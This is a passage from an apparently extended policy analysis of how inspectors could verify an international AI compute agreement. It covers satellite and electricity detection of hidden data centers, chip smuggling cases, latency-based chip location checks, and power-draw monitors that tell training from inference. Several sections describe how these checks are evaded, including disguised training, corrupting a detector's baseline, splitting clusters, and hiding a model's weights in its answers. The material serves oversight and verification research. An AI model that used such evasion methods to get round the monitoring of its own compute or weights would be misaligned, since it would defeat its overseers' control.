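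The main test behind the 10-megawatt limit used a computer program by the researcher Joshua Clymer that classifies satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the program recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. They don't give the number of larger sites or say how often the program mistook other buildings for data centers.

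Four failures are weak evidence, because a program that could recognize half of all small data centers would still miss all four about 6% of the time. The sample also had no site between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the program's limit could be anywhere in that range (roughly 3,200 to 10,000 H100-equivalents). Recognizing a data center in a chosen image is also easier than finding one in a whole country, where even a 1% false alarm rate would produce thousands of wrong leads.

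Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can mostly detect sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is hiding them, but can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000. They note that the 10,000 figure rests on a single analysis of public information. More effort or secret methods might find smaller sites. They consider the effects of deliberate concealment very uncertain.

### Electricity records

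Electricity records may reveal a data center that looks like an ordinary building, because it draws a high, nearly constant load while most businesses use much less power at night. An inspector with a utility's records could list every customer with such a load and compare the list with the declared sites.

The list would include many innocent customers. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate, probably too low, of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts, and most of these may have few AI chips. Smelters, chip factories, paper mills and chemical plants also run around the clock. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each, which is enough to power 50,000 H100s or more.

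Inspectors could visit every site on a list of this length. Scher and colleagues suggest sending them to every aluminum smelter to make sure that nobody has turned one into a secret data center. Inspectors would have far more trouble checking sites with smaller loads. The same estimate gives 10,000 to 30,000 data centers above 100 kilowatts, and millions of other businesses use that much power.

A state that is hiding a site can also withhold or falsify utility records, and a site with its own power plant may not appear in them at all. But if inspectors know that the grid still supplies a factory that has stopped producing, they have good reason to visit it. Combining electricity records with satellite images narrows the list of suspected sites more than either source could alone, because an owner who disguises a building still has to explain its electricity use.

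### People and intelligence agencies

The people who build, supply and run an undeclared data center could reveal its existence. Baker and colleagues point out that data centers need many specialized components besides chips, so the records of cooling and electrical suppliers could expose an undeclared site. Pictures that construction workers post online could also reveal one. When inspectors visit declared sites, they could check for hidden rooms.

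Human sources become less useful as sites shrink, though perhaps more slowly than images do. Suppose, for illustration, each person who knows about a secret site has a one in 1,000 chance of reporting it in any year. With 300 such people, the chance that at least one reports it is 26% a year. With 30, it is 3%. Nobody has measured the real rate for AI data centers. The case for relying on whistleblowers comes from arms control, where defectors exposed programs that inspectors had missed.

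Intelligence agencies may learn little by intercepting a data center's outside traffic, because most training data moves between chips inside the building. Sensors for vibration, noise or radio emissions have to be close to the site, so agencies can use them to confirm a suspicion but not to search a whole country. Automated monitoring has also fallen short when used for other purposes. An AI security engineer interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of open-source intelligence, said of years of attempts to flag unusual server behavior, "we never really succeeded at that."

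No agency publishes the share of secret data centers it finds, and none could know that share. In *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, ChinaTalk offers an outside count of Chinese computing power and can only hope that the US government secretly keeps a credible estimate of its own. The claim that intelligence agencies would catch a large hidden project is plausible, but the public has no evidence to test it.

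### How much a state could hide

Koopmanschap and Barten treat the million or so chips without a traceable owner as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. The limit is useful for ruling out a secret project of 10 million chips. It may be too high for any one state, which would probably control only a fraction of the world's untraceable chips. But a government could also hide chips that belong to a well-known company, and the limit doesn't count those, so it may be too low. The limit also rises as the world's stock grows. If 5% of chips remained untraceable in a stock of 40 million, the limit would be 2 million.

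Other figures are just as uncertain. The AI 2040 scenario's covert project of 500,000 H100-equivalents is an assumption in a story, and *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines only one way to hide 100,000. It finds that a state could power and cool a cluster of that size on the seabed, but would have great difficulty maintaining it. When Meta trained a Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected failures interrupted training 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would have a failure about every half hour, and technicians couldn't reach the machines to repair them.

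Experience with underwater data centers is also on a much smaller scale. Microsoft's best-known trial used 240 kilowatts, while 100,000 H100s would need about 150 megawatts. Teague and colleagues conclude that only a rich state willing to accept high costs and long delays could build an underwater site that large, and that such a state would be more likely to hide chips underground or in an industrial building. They think heat sensors would probably miss a working underwater site in most conditions. Observers would have the best chance of detecting one during construction and maintenance, when shipyards and cable-laying vessels would be busy. Satellite images can likewise show land clearing and building work at an ordinary site for months or years before the chips start running.

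These estimates don't cover how long a site could stay hidden. The table shows how long a hidden site would need to complete training runs of two sizes, if its chips ran at 40% of their peak 8-bit speed. The smaller size is the limit on training runs in MIRI's draft treaty, and the larger is the threshold in California's law.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Time for 10^24 operations | Time for 10^26 operations |
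|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3.5 hours | 15 days |
| 10,000 | 1.5 days | 5 months |
| 1,000 | 15 days | 4 years |
| 100 | 5 months | 40 years |

Data centers that outsiders can't see are mostly too slow for training runs of 10^26 operations. A site with 1,000 chips would need four years, which would give employees and intelligence agencies time to expose it. The same site could finish a run of 10^24 operations in about two weeks, and satellite analysts would probably never notice it. A treaty that sets its limit at 10^24 operations therefore can't rely on finding the buildings.

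### Why smaller sites matter more each year

If training methods keep improving at the rate that Scher and colleagues cite, a factor of three a year, a model that needs a site of 100,000 H100-equivalents to train today would need about 33,000 next year, 11,000 the year after and 3,700 in three years. Today's site would be difficult to hide, but in a little over two years the same model could be trained at a site near the limit of what satellites can detect.

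Better hardware also reduces the size of the data center needed to train a given model. The think tank CNAS (2024) projected that better algorithms and hardware together would cut the cost of training a model of a given ability about a thousandfold in five years, or fourfold each year. These trends could slow, especially if an agreement restricted research.

Distributed training makes undeclared data centers harder to find because several sites can work on one model. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart warn that several groups of perhaps 5,000 chips could together carry out a large training run, so inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centers. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could be split into 20 sites of 5,000, each too small for satellites to detect reliably.

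Splitting a cluster also gives inspectors more chances to find part of it. If each of the 20 sites had an 11% chance of discovery, independent of the others, inspectors would have a 90% chance of finding at least one. They could then use that site's staff, suppliers and network connections to look for the rest. Splitting helps a cheat only if the chance of finding each site falls faster than the number of sites rises. Judging by the evidence from satellite images, this may well happen below 10 megawatts, but human sources could partly offset that drop.

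Running a trained model takes much less hardware than training one. A cybersecurity director quoted in *Signals in the Noise* said that running a leading system takes at least 8 to 16 chips, or 72 or more for some designs. Outsiders cannot find a computer of that size from its building or its power use.

Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking the chips instead of searching for the buildings. Very few companies make advanced chips, and inspectors can account for a chip they have tracked since it left the factory as easily in a group of 16 as in a group of 100,000. Koopmanschap and Barten similarly conclude that if tracking worked perfectly, inspectors would need to search for hidden sites only once, when an agreement began, because no new chips could reach those sites afterward. Each chip that went untracked would add to the stock they had to search for.

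## What chip smuggling and location checks show

Tracking chips from the factory works only if owners can't secretly remove chips from the count. US export controls are the closest existing test of this. Since October 2022 the United States has required a license to sell its best AI chips to China, and Chinese buyers have paid middlemen to get them without one. The middlemen want to hide where the chips go, and the Chinese government has little reason to help find them.

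### How many chips got through

In a 2025 report for the think tank CNAS, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle figure of 140,000. The range is wide because nobody has counted the smuggled chips, so researchers have to extrapolate from the cases that became public.

The dollar value of the trade gives a rough cross-check on the number of chips smuggled. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites a Financial Times finding that $1 billion of Nvidia chips reached China in three months. If a chip and its share of the server cost about $40,000, that is 25,000 chips, or 100,000 a year at that rate. The true number could be lower, since smuggled chips sell at a markup.

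A search for AI chips in trade records will miss most smuggled shipments, because smugglers label them as something else. The nonprofit C4ADS examined transactions from 2022 to 2025 and identified $13.4 million of restricted Nvidia chips on regional trade routes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. American prosecutors allege that a single scheme moved 38 times as much in a few weeks.

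Nvidia has called the diversion found by authorities and the media insignificant compared with the capacity China already has, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). That may be true of those cases, but 140,000 chips as fast as an H100 would equal about an eighth of the computing power attributed to Chinese companies at the end of 2025, though less than 1% of the world's. An error of that size would therefore distort China's declaration much more than a world inventory.

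### How the diversions came to light

The House Select Committee on the CCP, which investigates China's ruling party for the US Congress, lists several prosecutions for chip smuggling. In Operation Gatekeeper, announced in December 2025, one defendant pleaded guilty and two others face charges. They allegedly exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips. Warehouse workers labeled the chips with an invented brand name, and the export papers described them as adapters.

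A larger case, from March 2026, involves a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two associates. According to the charges, as summarized in Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026), a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and about $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. The committee counts the whole $2.5 billion as diverted. At $40,000 per chip, $510 million corresponds to about 13,000 chips and $2.5 billion to about 63,000. Prosecutors also allege that the group showed inspectors replica servers in place of the missing ones. No court has yet tested these claims.

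The committee explains how the smugglers worked but seldom how investigators caught them. It calls enforcement largely reactive, since cases often begin after somebody has already rerouted or relabeled the chips. More is known about how four other cases became public:

- Singapore's police arrested nine people in February 2025 over servers sold through a shell company. The home affairs minister said the investigation began with an anonymous tip.
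- Researchers found in 2024 that Huawei's Ascend 910B processor contained a part made by TSMC, which may not supply Huawei. TSMC had made nearly three million of these parts for another Chinese firm, Sophgo, which passed them on.
- Bloomberg reported that servers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips were in a Shanghai data center. Their manufacturer, Gigabyte, then confirmed that it had shipped them to a customer in Malaysia, according to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*.
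- The Justice Department took over an investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that denies wrongdoing, after a senior Nvidia executive contacted Commerce officials, according to a New York Times report that Infobae cites.

None of these accounts describes a routine inspection uncovering the problem, and the Sophgo case shows that even perfect factory records can list the wrong owner. Inspections can also give false reassurance, because a count shows only where the chips were that day, and only if the machines were genuine. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, cited such a count when he said of Megaspeed that his company had studied its deployments and "counted every one" of the chips.

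Large fines may not deter chip smugglers, because shell companies often disappear before anyone can collect. Mondaq (2026) puts the maximum civil penalty at about $370,000 per violation or twice the value of the violation, whichever is greater. Suppose a smuggler earns 30% of a shipment's value if undetected, but loses the shipment and pays twice its value if caught. A 9% chance of detection would then remove the expected profit. If the smuggler can escape the fine and risks only the shipment, the required chance rises to 23%. Once the buyer has received and paid for the chips, the smuggler may have nothing left to lose.

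### How a chip can prove where it is

Smugglers separate chips from their papers and serial labels, but location verification relies on the chip itself. A modern AI chip contains a secret key that it can use to sign messages, and the signature identifies the chip. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a new random number each time, so nobody can prepare the answer in advance. The chip signs the number and returns it, and the server checks the signature and how long the exchange took.

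Light in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond. The signal has to go out and come back, so if the exchange takes *t* milliseconds,

maximum distance = 200 km × *t* / 2.

A reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometers away. Since cables bend and signing the reply takes time, the chip is probably much closer.

Suppose the server is in Singapore and the owner says the chip is in Malaysia. The nearest Chinese province, Hainan, is nearly 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, so a chip there would need almost 20 milliseconds to reply over fiber. A 10-millisecond reply rules out China, although the chip could still be in Indonesia. Radio signals travel through air about 50% faster than light through fiber, so a cautious verifier would assume the chip could be up to 1,500 kilometers away, which still rules out China.

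Because signals can't travel faster than light, a quick reply is strong evidence that a chip is near the server timing it. A slow reply may come from a distant chip, or from a nearby one whose reply was delayed by its owner or a congested network. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometers from the Chinese border, so a 10-millisecond reply to a server there would not rule out much of southern China. Using several servers can narrow the area, because the chip has to be within the maximum distance that each reply time allows.

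A smuggler could leave a computer in Malaysia to forward the random number to a chip in China, but the extra distance would measurably delay the reply. To get around the check, the smuggler would have to extract the chip's secret key and install it in a computer near the landmark. Designers try to make the key impossible to extract, but a state with a good laboratory might be able to extract it from some chips.

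### Chips that do not reply

A chip will not reply to a location check if it is switched off, broken, in storage, or running in a data center with no outside connection. If 2% of a declared stock of 100,000 H100s did not reply, 2,000 chips would need an explanation. Working together at 40% of their peak 8-bit speed, those chips could perform 10^24 operations, the training limit in MIRI's draft treaty, in about a week.

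Visits and signed replies make up for each other's weaknesses. An inspector who visits only the chips that did not reply has 2,000 to examine instead of 100,000. The inspector can have each one switched on and made to sign a number on the spot. A replica server would fail that test because it has no key. If the owner says a chip is broken, the inspector can take it away or watch it being destroyed.

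Chips can also be moved between checks. A chip that passes a location check in Malaysia every Monday could, in principle, spend the rest of the week elsewhere, though shipping servers back and forth would waste most of their working time. Frequent checks at unpredictable times would make moving them pointless.

### Nvidia's tool and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia already has a product that could support such checks. Customers install its Fleet Intelligence software on their servers to report the chips' use, temperature, power and faults to an Nvidia cloud service. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the time chips took to communicate with Nvidia's servers could indicate which country they were in. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool. It said the tool already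 covered more than 100,000 data center AI chips and that it would continue to check chips at customers' sites after delivery.

That is around 1% of the world's AI chips, and the customers who installed the tool voluntarily are the least likely to smuggle chips. The new requirement covers some riskier buyers, but only those in the cloud business. For example, one indictment alleges that a Florida real estate company served as a front for exporting Nvidia chips, and the requirement would not cover a company like that.

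TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* reports that Nvidia hasn't disclosed penalties for customers who refuse, and TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) says the company hasn't explained exactly how it will verify location during audits. The tool works with three generations of chips, but it offers cryptographic proof of identity only for the newer two, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, and not for the oldest, which includes the H100. This may be a limit of the software, because engineers have demonstrated delay-based checks with H100s.

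Congress may soon require some form of location check. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location verification for exported advanced chips and would make manufacturers report credible signs of diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. On 3 December 2026, the last lawmaker whose approval the act needed agreed to include it in the annual defense bill, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. The defense bill would also include two related measures. The AI Overwatch Act would increase congressional oversight of chip exports to China, and the Match Act would press US allies to stop selling China chipmaking equipment. Congress still had to pass the defense bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

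The effect of the Chip Security Act will depend on what Commerce accepts as verification. The text allows site inspections, sworn statements by companies, or signals from the chips. A sworn statement makes lying riskier for a company with assets in the United States, but a shell company that already forges its customer records would forge the statement too.

### Renting chips instead of moving them

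The House committee cites a report that the Chinese company ByteDance was remotely using about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips (more than 80,000 H100-equivalents) in Malaysia through a local cloud company. A location check would have found them all in the right place. Export rules at the time didn't cover this kind of access.

The Commerce Department changed that on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to supply advanced chips to overseas data centers that provide large amounts of computing to companies based in China, Macau and other restricted countries. The limit is 12 million units of Total Processing Performance, or about 750 H100s, and applies to a single data center or a group of linked ones. A customer might stay below it by renting 700 H100s from each of several unconnected providers, but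 sites count together if they share a job.

The rule treats silence as evidence, much as the economic theory of disclosure recommends. If a data center refuses to give its supplier information about its customers, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule also covers installed chips, so an owner needs permission to start renting them to a restricted company. One weak point is an exemption for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos or products for users, because somebody would have to check that a customer who claims it is not training a language model.

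Chips bound for Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now need a license too, because Commerce considers the risk of diversion there higher than usual. American companies are exempt if the required reports are filed. Malaysia's trade minister said that data centers there would also have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). American export reports and Malaysian import reports would then describe the same chips, so a smuggler would need to falsify both.

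The remote access rule may not survive a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the bureau used to advise that providing computing capacity was a service outside its regulations, and that it had supported a bill to extend its powers. Nvidia says it will apply the rule worldwide and supports a law to give it a stronger legal basis.

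### Backdoors, cost and chips already sold

Buyers may fear that a chip that reports its location could also spy on them or be shut down remotely. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that its chips had any. It also says that its monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, can't disable a chip or change how it works. Jacobs adds in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that customers manage the software themselves and can inspect its code.

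These assurances answer the objection reasonably well for Fleet Intelligence, but an unwilling customer could switch that tool off. Future laws could also go further. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the Chip Security Act, plans to propose requiring every advanced chip to verify a license before it connects. A government that expects such a law has good reason to distrust even a harmless location check.

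Cost and feasibility look like smaller obstacles. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the act's requirements untested and possibly unworkable in March 2026. Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, though they never put this in writing and Nvidia hasn't confirmed it. According to Infobae, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, concluded in September that signals from chips would be the cheapest of the act's three options.

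Chips already in China are a harder problem. Their owners won't install the software, and locating a chip doesn't recover it. Finding a chip there may not even prove it was smuggled, since the US government began licensing some H200 sales to China in January 2026. The problem shrinks as those chips age, but only if no more are smuggled in. At 140,000 chips a year, two years of smuggling would nearly reach the 300,000 untracked chips that Plan A's target allows in a stock of 20 million.

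### Declarations by owners who want to be believed

An owner who wants to prove a declaration true is in a much better position than American customs officials, because the owner can install the software, keep the chips online, and let inspectors visit any that don't reply. A quick signed reply is then better evidence than an invoice or a serial number, and the check is easy to repeat. The smuggling record is therefore a poor guide to how well location checks would work for a cooperative company. It better illustrates what happens when private middlemen find a market for undeclared chips.

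To test whether a declaration is complete, inspectors also need to know which chips should respond to location checks. The manufacturer could provide this list by registering each chip's public key, which lets others check the chip's signatures, before the chip leaves the factory. Inspectors could then identify the particular chips missing from a national inventory and question each one's last known owner. An agreement between states would need a similar register from every manufacturer. American officials estimated that Huawei could make at most about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025. Unless Huawei shared a register, the United States would have no list to check China's count of those chips against.

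## Measured tests of what chips are doing

The time a chip takes to reply to a message can show which country it is in, but not whether it is training a banned model or serving customers. To check a declaration of use, inspectors need evidence of the work itself. They can rerun some of the declared work and compare the results, which helps confirm that it took place. Measuring the chips' electricity use is better suited to finding undeclared work. Most experiments on these methods date from 2026 and used at most a handful of chips.

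### Snapshots, records and reruns

Much of this research grew from a design that Shavit (2023) proposed in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*. During training, each chip's memory holds part of the model's weights, which change with every step. At random moments, the chip's built-in software would pause the work, copy those weights to the owner's storage and compute a hash, a short fingerprint of the data that is practically impossible to forge. The moments would be random because an owner who knew them in advance could swap in innocent weights just before each one.

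The owner would also keep a record of every training run, including the data in the order it was used, the settings, and full copies of the weights saved at intervals. Inspectors would at first receive only hashes of this record, which would not reveal its contents but would later let inspectors check that the owner had not changed it.

Inspectors would then pick chips at random, confirm their serial numbers, look for tampering and read the stored hashes. For each hash, the owner would have to produce the training record that led to those weights. To test the record, inspectors would load one saved copy of the weights, repeat the training up to the next saved copy, and compare their result with that copy. Small hardware errors prevent an exact match, so inspectors would have to accept a slight difference. All this would happen on a cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection.

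Suppose an owner with 100,000 H100s spends a year on a secret run of about 10^25 operations. At full 16-bit speed, the run needs 314 chips. If a chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average and inspectors look back 30 days, a chip from the run has a 95% chance of holding at least one. A randomly chosen chip therefore exposes the run about 0.3% of the time, and the chance that 771 inspections over the year will catch it is

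1 − (1 − 0.00298)^771 ≈ 90%.

Inspectors would have to examine 24,300 chips a year, nearly a quarter of the owner's stock, to catch a training run the size of GPT-3's (about 3 × 10^23 operations).

Shavit estimated that 232 inspectors could catch runs of 10^25 operations in a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. That is fewer than the 280 inspectors the IAEA had in 2021. The scenario is still realistic, since those chips equal 30 million H100s and Epoch AI's coverage figures imply about 33 million for late 2026. But each inspector would have to examine 1,000 chips a year, and the limit of 10^24 operations in MIRI's draft treaty would require about ten times as many inspectors.

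Much of the design has not been built. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) say in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that there is not yet any firmware that can prove it is monitoring a chip honestly. Training records are also hard to protect against forgery. Researchers had found ways to fake the records in an earlier scheme, and Shavit's version has to withstand a state willing to spend more on a fake than the original training cost. Shavit also saw no simple way to tell whether a chip was training a model or doing something else, such as climate modeling, and concluded that some chips would have to be exempt until researchers found a way to do so.

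### Rerunning a model's answers

Researchers have made more progress with rerunning inference. A language model usually picks each token partly at random. If the server records the seed that generates its random numbers, anyone with the weights can repeat the calculation and should nearly always get the same token.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) used four open models to test a check meant to catch a thief who smuggles a model's weights out of a data center by hiding them in its answers. For the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check limited the hidden information to less than 0.5% of what the answers could otherwise carry, with a false positive rate of 0.01%. That would slow the theft at least 200-fold.

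Even a false-positive rate of 0.01% produces 100 false alarms in a million checks. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) accumulates evidence across responses to keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen level, however long the monitoring lasts. In tests on four models, the method quickly caught simulated thieves who didn't know the seed. Some who knew the seed and leaked only a few hundredths of a bit per token went undetected for 250 responses. At 0.03 bits per token, copying a one-terabyte model would take about 270 trillion tokens, but leaking a 128-bit password would take only about 4,300.

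Rerunning a sample of answers can give good evidence that a declared model produced them, but it can't show what else the same chips did in the same hour. One suggestion in a discussion of MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* is to verify inference first and audit finished models until methods for verifying training are ready. That would leave undeclared training to other methods.

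### Recognizing training from outside

Training and inference load a chip differently. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tried to tell the two apart using nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, taking each reading once a second. Their classifier identified training with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly labeled 3.06% of the other runs as training.

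That error rate is a serious problem when hidden training is rare. If ten of a data center's 10,000 jobs were hidden training, the classifier would probably catch all ten but also flag about 306 legitimate jobs, so 97% of its alarms would be false. Its accuracy also fell to 43% against the hardest disguise. The operator also controls the software that supplies the readings, so it could replay old ones unless the chip had protections against this.

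Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 so that they didn't have to rely on the operator's software. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 open models and 25 other workloads, including an idle chip. Their classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. It could distinguish training mainly because updating the model's weights can cause a brief, deep dip in power.

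Another 680 recordings contained training that the researchers had disguised in four ways. They trained the classifier on three disguises at a time and tested it on the fourth. It detected at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises, but only 48–88% under the other. An extra rule raised that figure to at least 98%. The disguises also cut training speed by 28–69%, so a run that normally takes 100 days would take 139 to 326 days.

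### Learning only the permitted work

A classifier of this kind needs examples of prohibited training, and it may miss disguises that nobody has thought of. Tom Kimpson's *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* instead describes a detector that learns what the declared work looks like and flags everything else.

Kimpson clamped a probe to the supply cable of one H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current over several days, at about 200,000 readings per second. The chip ran a small language model with 168 million parameters. The declared work was idling, processing prompts and generating text. Kimpson cut the recordings into five-second windows, described the pattern of each with 25 numbers, and fitted a statistical model to windows of declared work. A window scored higher the more it differed from these. Kimpson set the threshold at the score exceeded by 5% of windows from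 separate recordings of text generation and idling.

The detector flagged at least 99.9% of windows of prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways. This figure comes from recordings that Kimpson used while developing the method, so it may be somewhat too high.

A stricter test used a day of recordings that Kimpson had set aside. They contained training episodes of five seconds to four minutes between periods of declared inference. The detector now ran continuously and raised an alarm when it flagged three of five successive windows. It detected all 188 episodes that were recorded in full, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. Because it missed none of the 188, its true miss rate for similar episodes is probably below 1.6%. All the episodes used the same kind of disguise, so the test did not measure the miss rate for other kinds.

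The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, and it came while the chip was idle. The chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours, generated text for less than half an hour, and read no prompts, so the test is much better evidence about idle chips than about busy ones. Even the idle results varied, with the detector flagging 9% of windows on one day and 0.1% on another. The recording equipment also lacked a filter to keep high-frequency noise out of the signal, and noise may have dominated the faint current of an idle chip.

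An alarm means only that the chip's current doesn't match the declared work. Undeclared test programs that involved no AI model kept the monitor in alarm 99.8% of the time. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which starts an investigation and may have an innocent explanation.

### When the baseline is wrong

The method depends on the baseline, the recordings of declared work used to train the detector and set its threshold. Inspectors have to make these recordings on the operator's own chips. Kimpson tested the effects of several changes to the baseline.

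| Baseline | Hidden training | Declared work |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | All 188 episodes detected | One false alarm in 8.8 hours |
| Text generation only | Most episodes began during an existing alarm | In alarm for 99.97% of idle time |
| Detector learns text generation only, but idle recordings also help set the threshold | All 188 episodes missed | No alarms |
| Complete, with 90 seconds of training added to the recordings that set the threshold | No windows of the hardest disguise detected | Fewer windows flagged than before |

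When inspectors record only text generation, the failure is obvious because the monitor raises alarms almost constantly. The failures in the last two rows are more dangerous because the monitor stops raising alarms. The additional recordings get high scores, which push the threshold above the scores of hidden training too. An operator could cause this deliberately by running training while inspectors record the baseline. In the last row, 90 seconds was enough to corrupt 28 minutes of recordings.

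Inspectors can test a monitor by having the operator run a known training job. This would immediately reveal the fault in the third row, where the monitor flagged only 0.17% of openly run training, compared with 100% for a working one. It would not reveal the fault in the last row, where the monitor still flagged more than 99% of openly run training but missed training under the hardest disguise. The test job therefore has to resemble the hidden work that worries inspectors.

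Inspectors would also need to watch the baseline being made and be sure that nothing else was running. Recomputing the declared jobs would show that they had run, but would not rule out other jobs running at the same time. It would probably be safest for inspectors to load the software themselves, though an operator with secret models might refuse. Inspectors would also have to record on several days, because a baseline from a single session flagged 29% of text generation on other days.

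A classifier trained on someone else's recordings avoids this problem but may mislabel the operator's work. When Kimpson rebuilt a version of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier and applied it to the new recordings, it labeled every window of prompt reading as training. The rebuilt version was less accurate than the original on the original data, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that inspectors would have to test any classifier on the operator's own work.

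### From one chip to ten thousand

If every chip behaved like Kimpson's and independently of the others, one false alarm per 8.8 hours would become

10,000 / 8.8 ≈ 1,100 alarms an hour

in a data center with 10,000 chips, or about 27,000 a day. At 15 minutes per alarm, about 280 inspectors would have to be on duty around the clock at this one site, more than Shavit's estimate for the whole world.

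This estimate is very uncertain because it rests on a single event. With 90% confidence, the true rate for 10,000 chips is between about 60 and 5,400 false alarms an hour. The range for text generation alone is even wider. Kimpson observed no false alarms in that half hour, but this is compatible with up to 63,000 an hour across 10,000 chips.

Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms. Idle chips were in alarm at most about 0.1% of the time, so around ten of 10,000 would be in alarm at any moment. A hidden job on 1,000 chips would trigger alarms on all of them at once and keep them in alarm. If inspectors responded only when at least 50 chips were in alarm together, they would get few false alarms, and someone using fewer than 50 H100s to evade detection would need more than nine months to complete 10^24 operations at 40% of peak speed.

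But this works only if false alarms are independent. A software update, a new model or a cooling fault could affect thousands of chips at once and look just like a large hidden job. Inspectors would have to know about such changes in advance and record a new baseline for each new kind of work.

### What the total energy can rule out

Every operation uses energy, so a chip's metered energy use puts some limit on how much work it did. Kimpson and colleagues calculated that limit from measurements on Nvidia A100s. The energy per operation depends on the number format, the data and the voltage, all of which the operator controls. A cheating operator can do the declared work with less energy and use the energy saved for hidden work.

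The hidden work that a meter can't rule out, as a share of the chip's capacity, is the smaller of

*h* × (*r*high − *r*low) / *r*hidden + *b*

and

(1 − *h*) × *g*.

Here *h* is the share of capacity that the declared work uses, and *r*high and *r*low are the highest and lowest energy per declared operation. *r*hidden is the lowest energy per hidden operation, *b* allows for uncertainty about the power the chip draws for things other than computing, and *g* is the speed of the hidden work's number format relative to the declared work's format.

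The researchers measured 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules per operation for declared 16-bit work and as little as 0.51 for hidden 8-bit work. The 8-bit work also runs twice as fast, so *g* is 2, and the measurements put *b* at about 0.26. In the worst case, *h* is 0.42 and both expressions equal 1.16. The amount of hidden work that the meter can't rule out is then greater than what the chip could do if it ran 16-bit operations at full speed the whole time. This is an upper bound that a real cheat may not reach, but the researchers also constructed a schedule that hid at least 0.41.

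For a chip declared idle, *h* is zero and the limit is *b*, about a quarter of the chip's capacity. An idle A100 drew between 63 and 96 watts, depending partly on whether it had just finished heavy work. Efficient hidden work might fit within that range. This limit supports the rule in MIRI's draft treaty that some chips must be switched off, because a chip that should draw no power has no such range in which work could be hidden.

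The meter is more useful if inspectors can rerun the declared work under the same conditions. In the most favorable case, this lowers the limit to 0.059, which would still allow a data center with 10,000 A100s to perform 10^24 operations in about two months.

### One meter for a whole building

When thousands of chips train one model, they compute together and then exchange results about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in the same rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) looked for this rhythm using a method, partly borrowed from sonar, that can follow a frequency as it drifts. The method requires only two power readings a second. In simulations, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs within five minutes, with a 1% false alarm rate.

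Only one of eight disguises worked against the method, hiding training in up to 73% of five-minute observations. But over a full day, the method caught at least 87% of the disguised runs, with a 0.1% chance of a false alarm. In small training experiments, the disguise also increased the compute needed to reach the same result by 93–267%.

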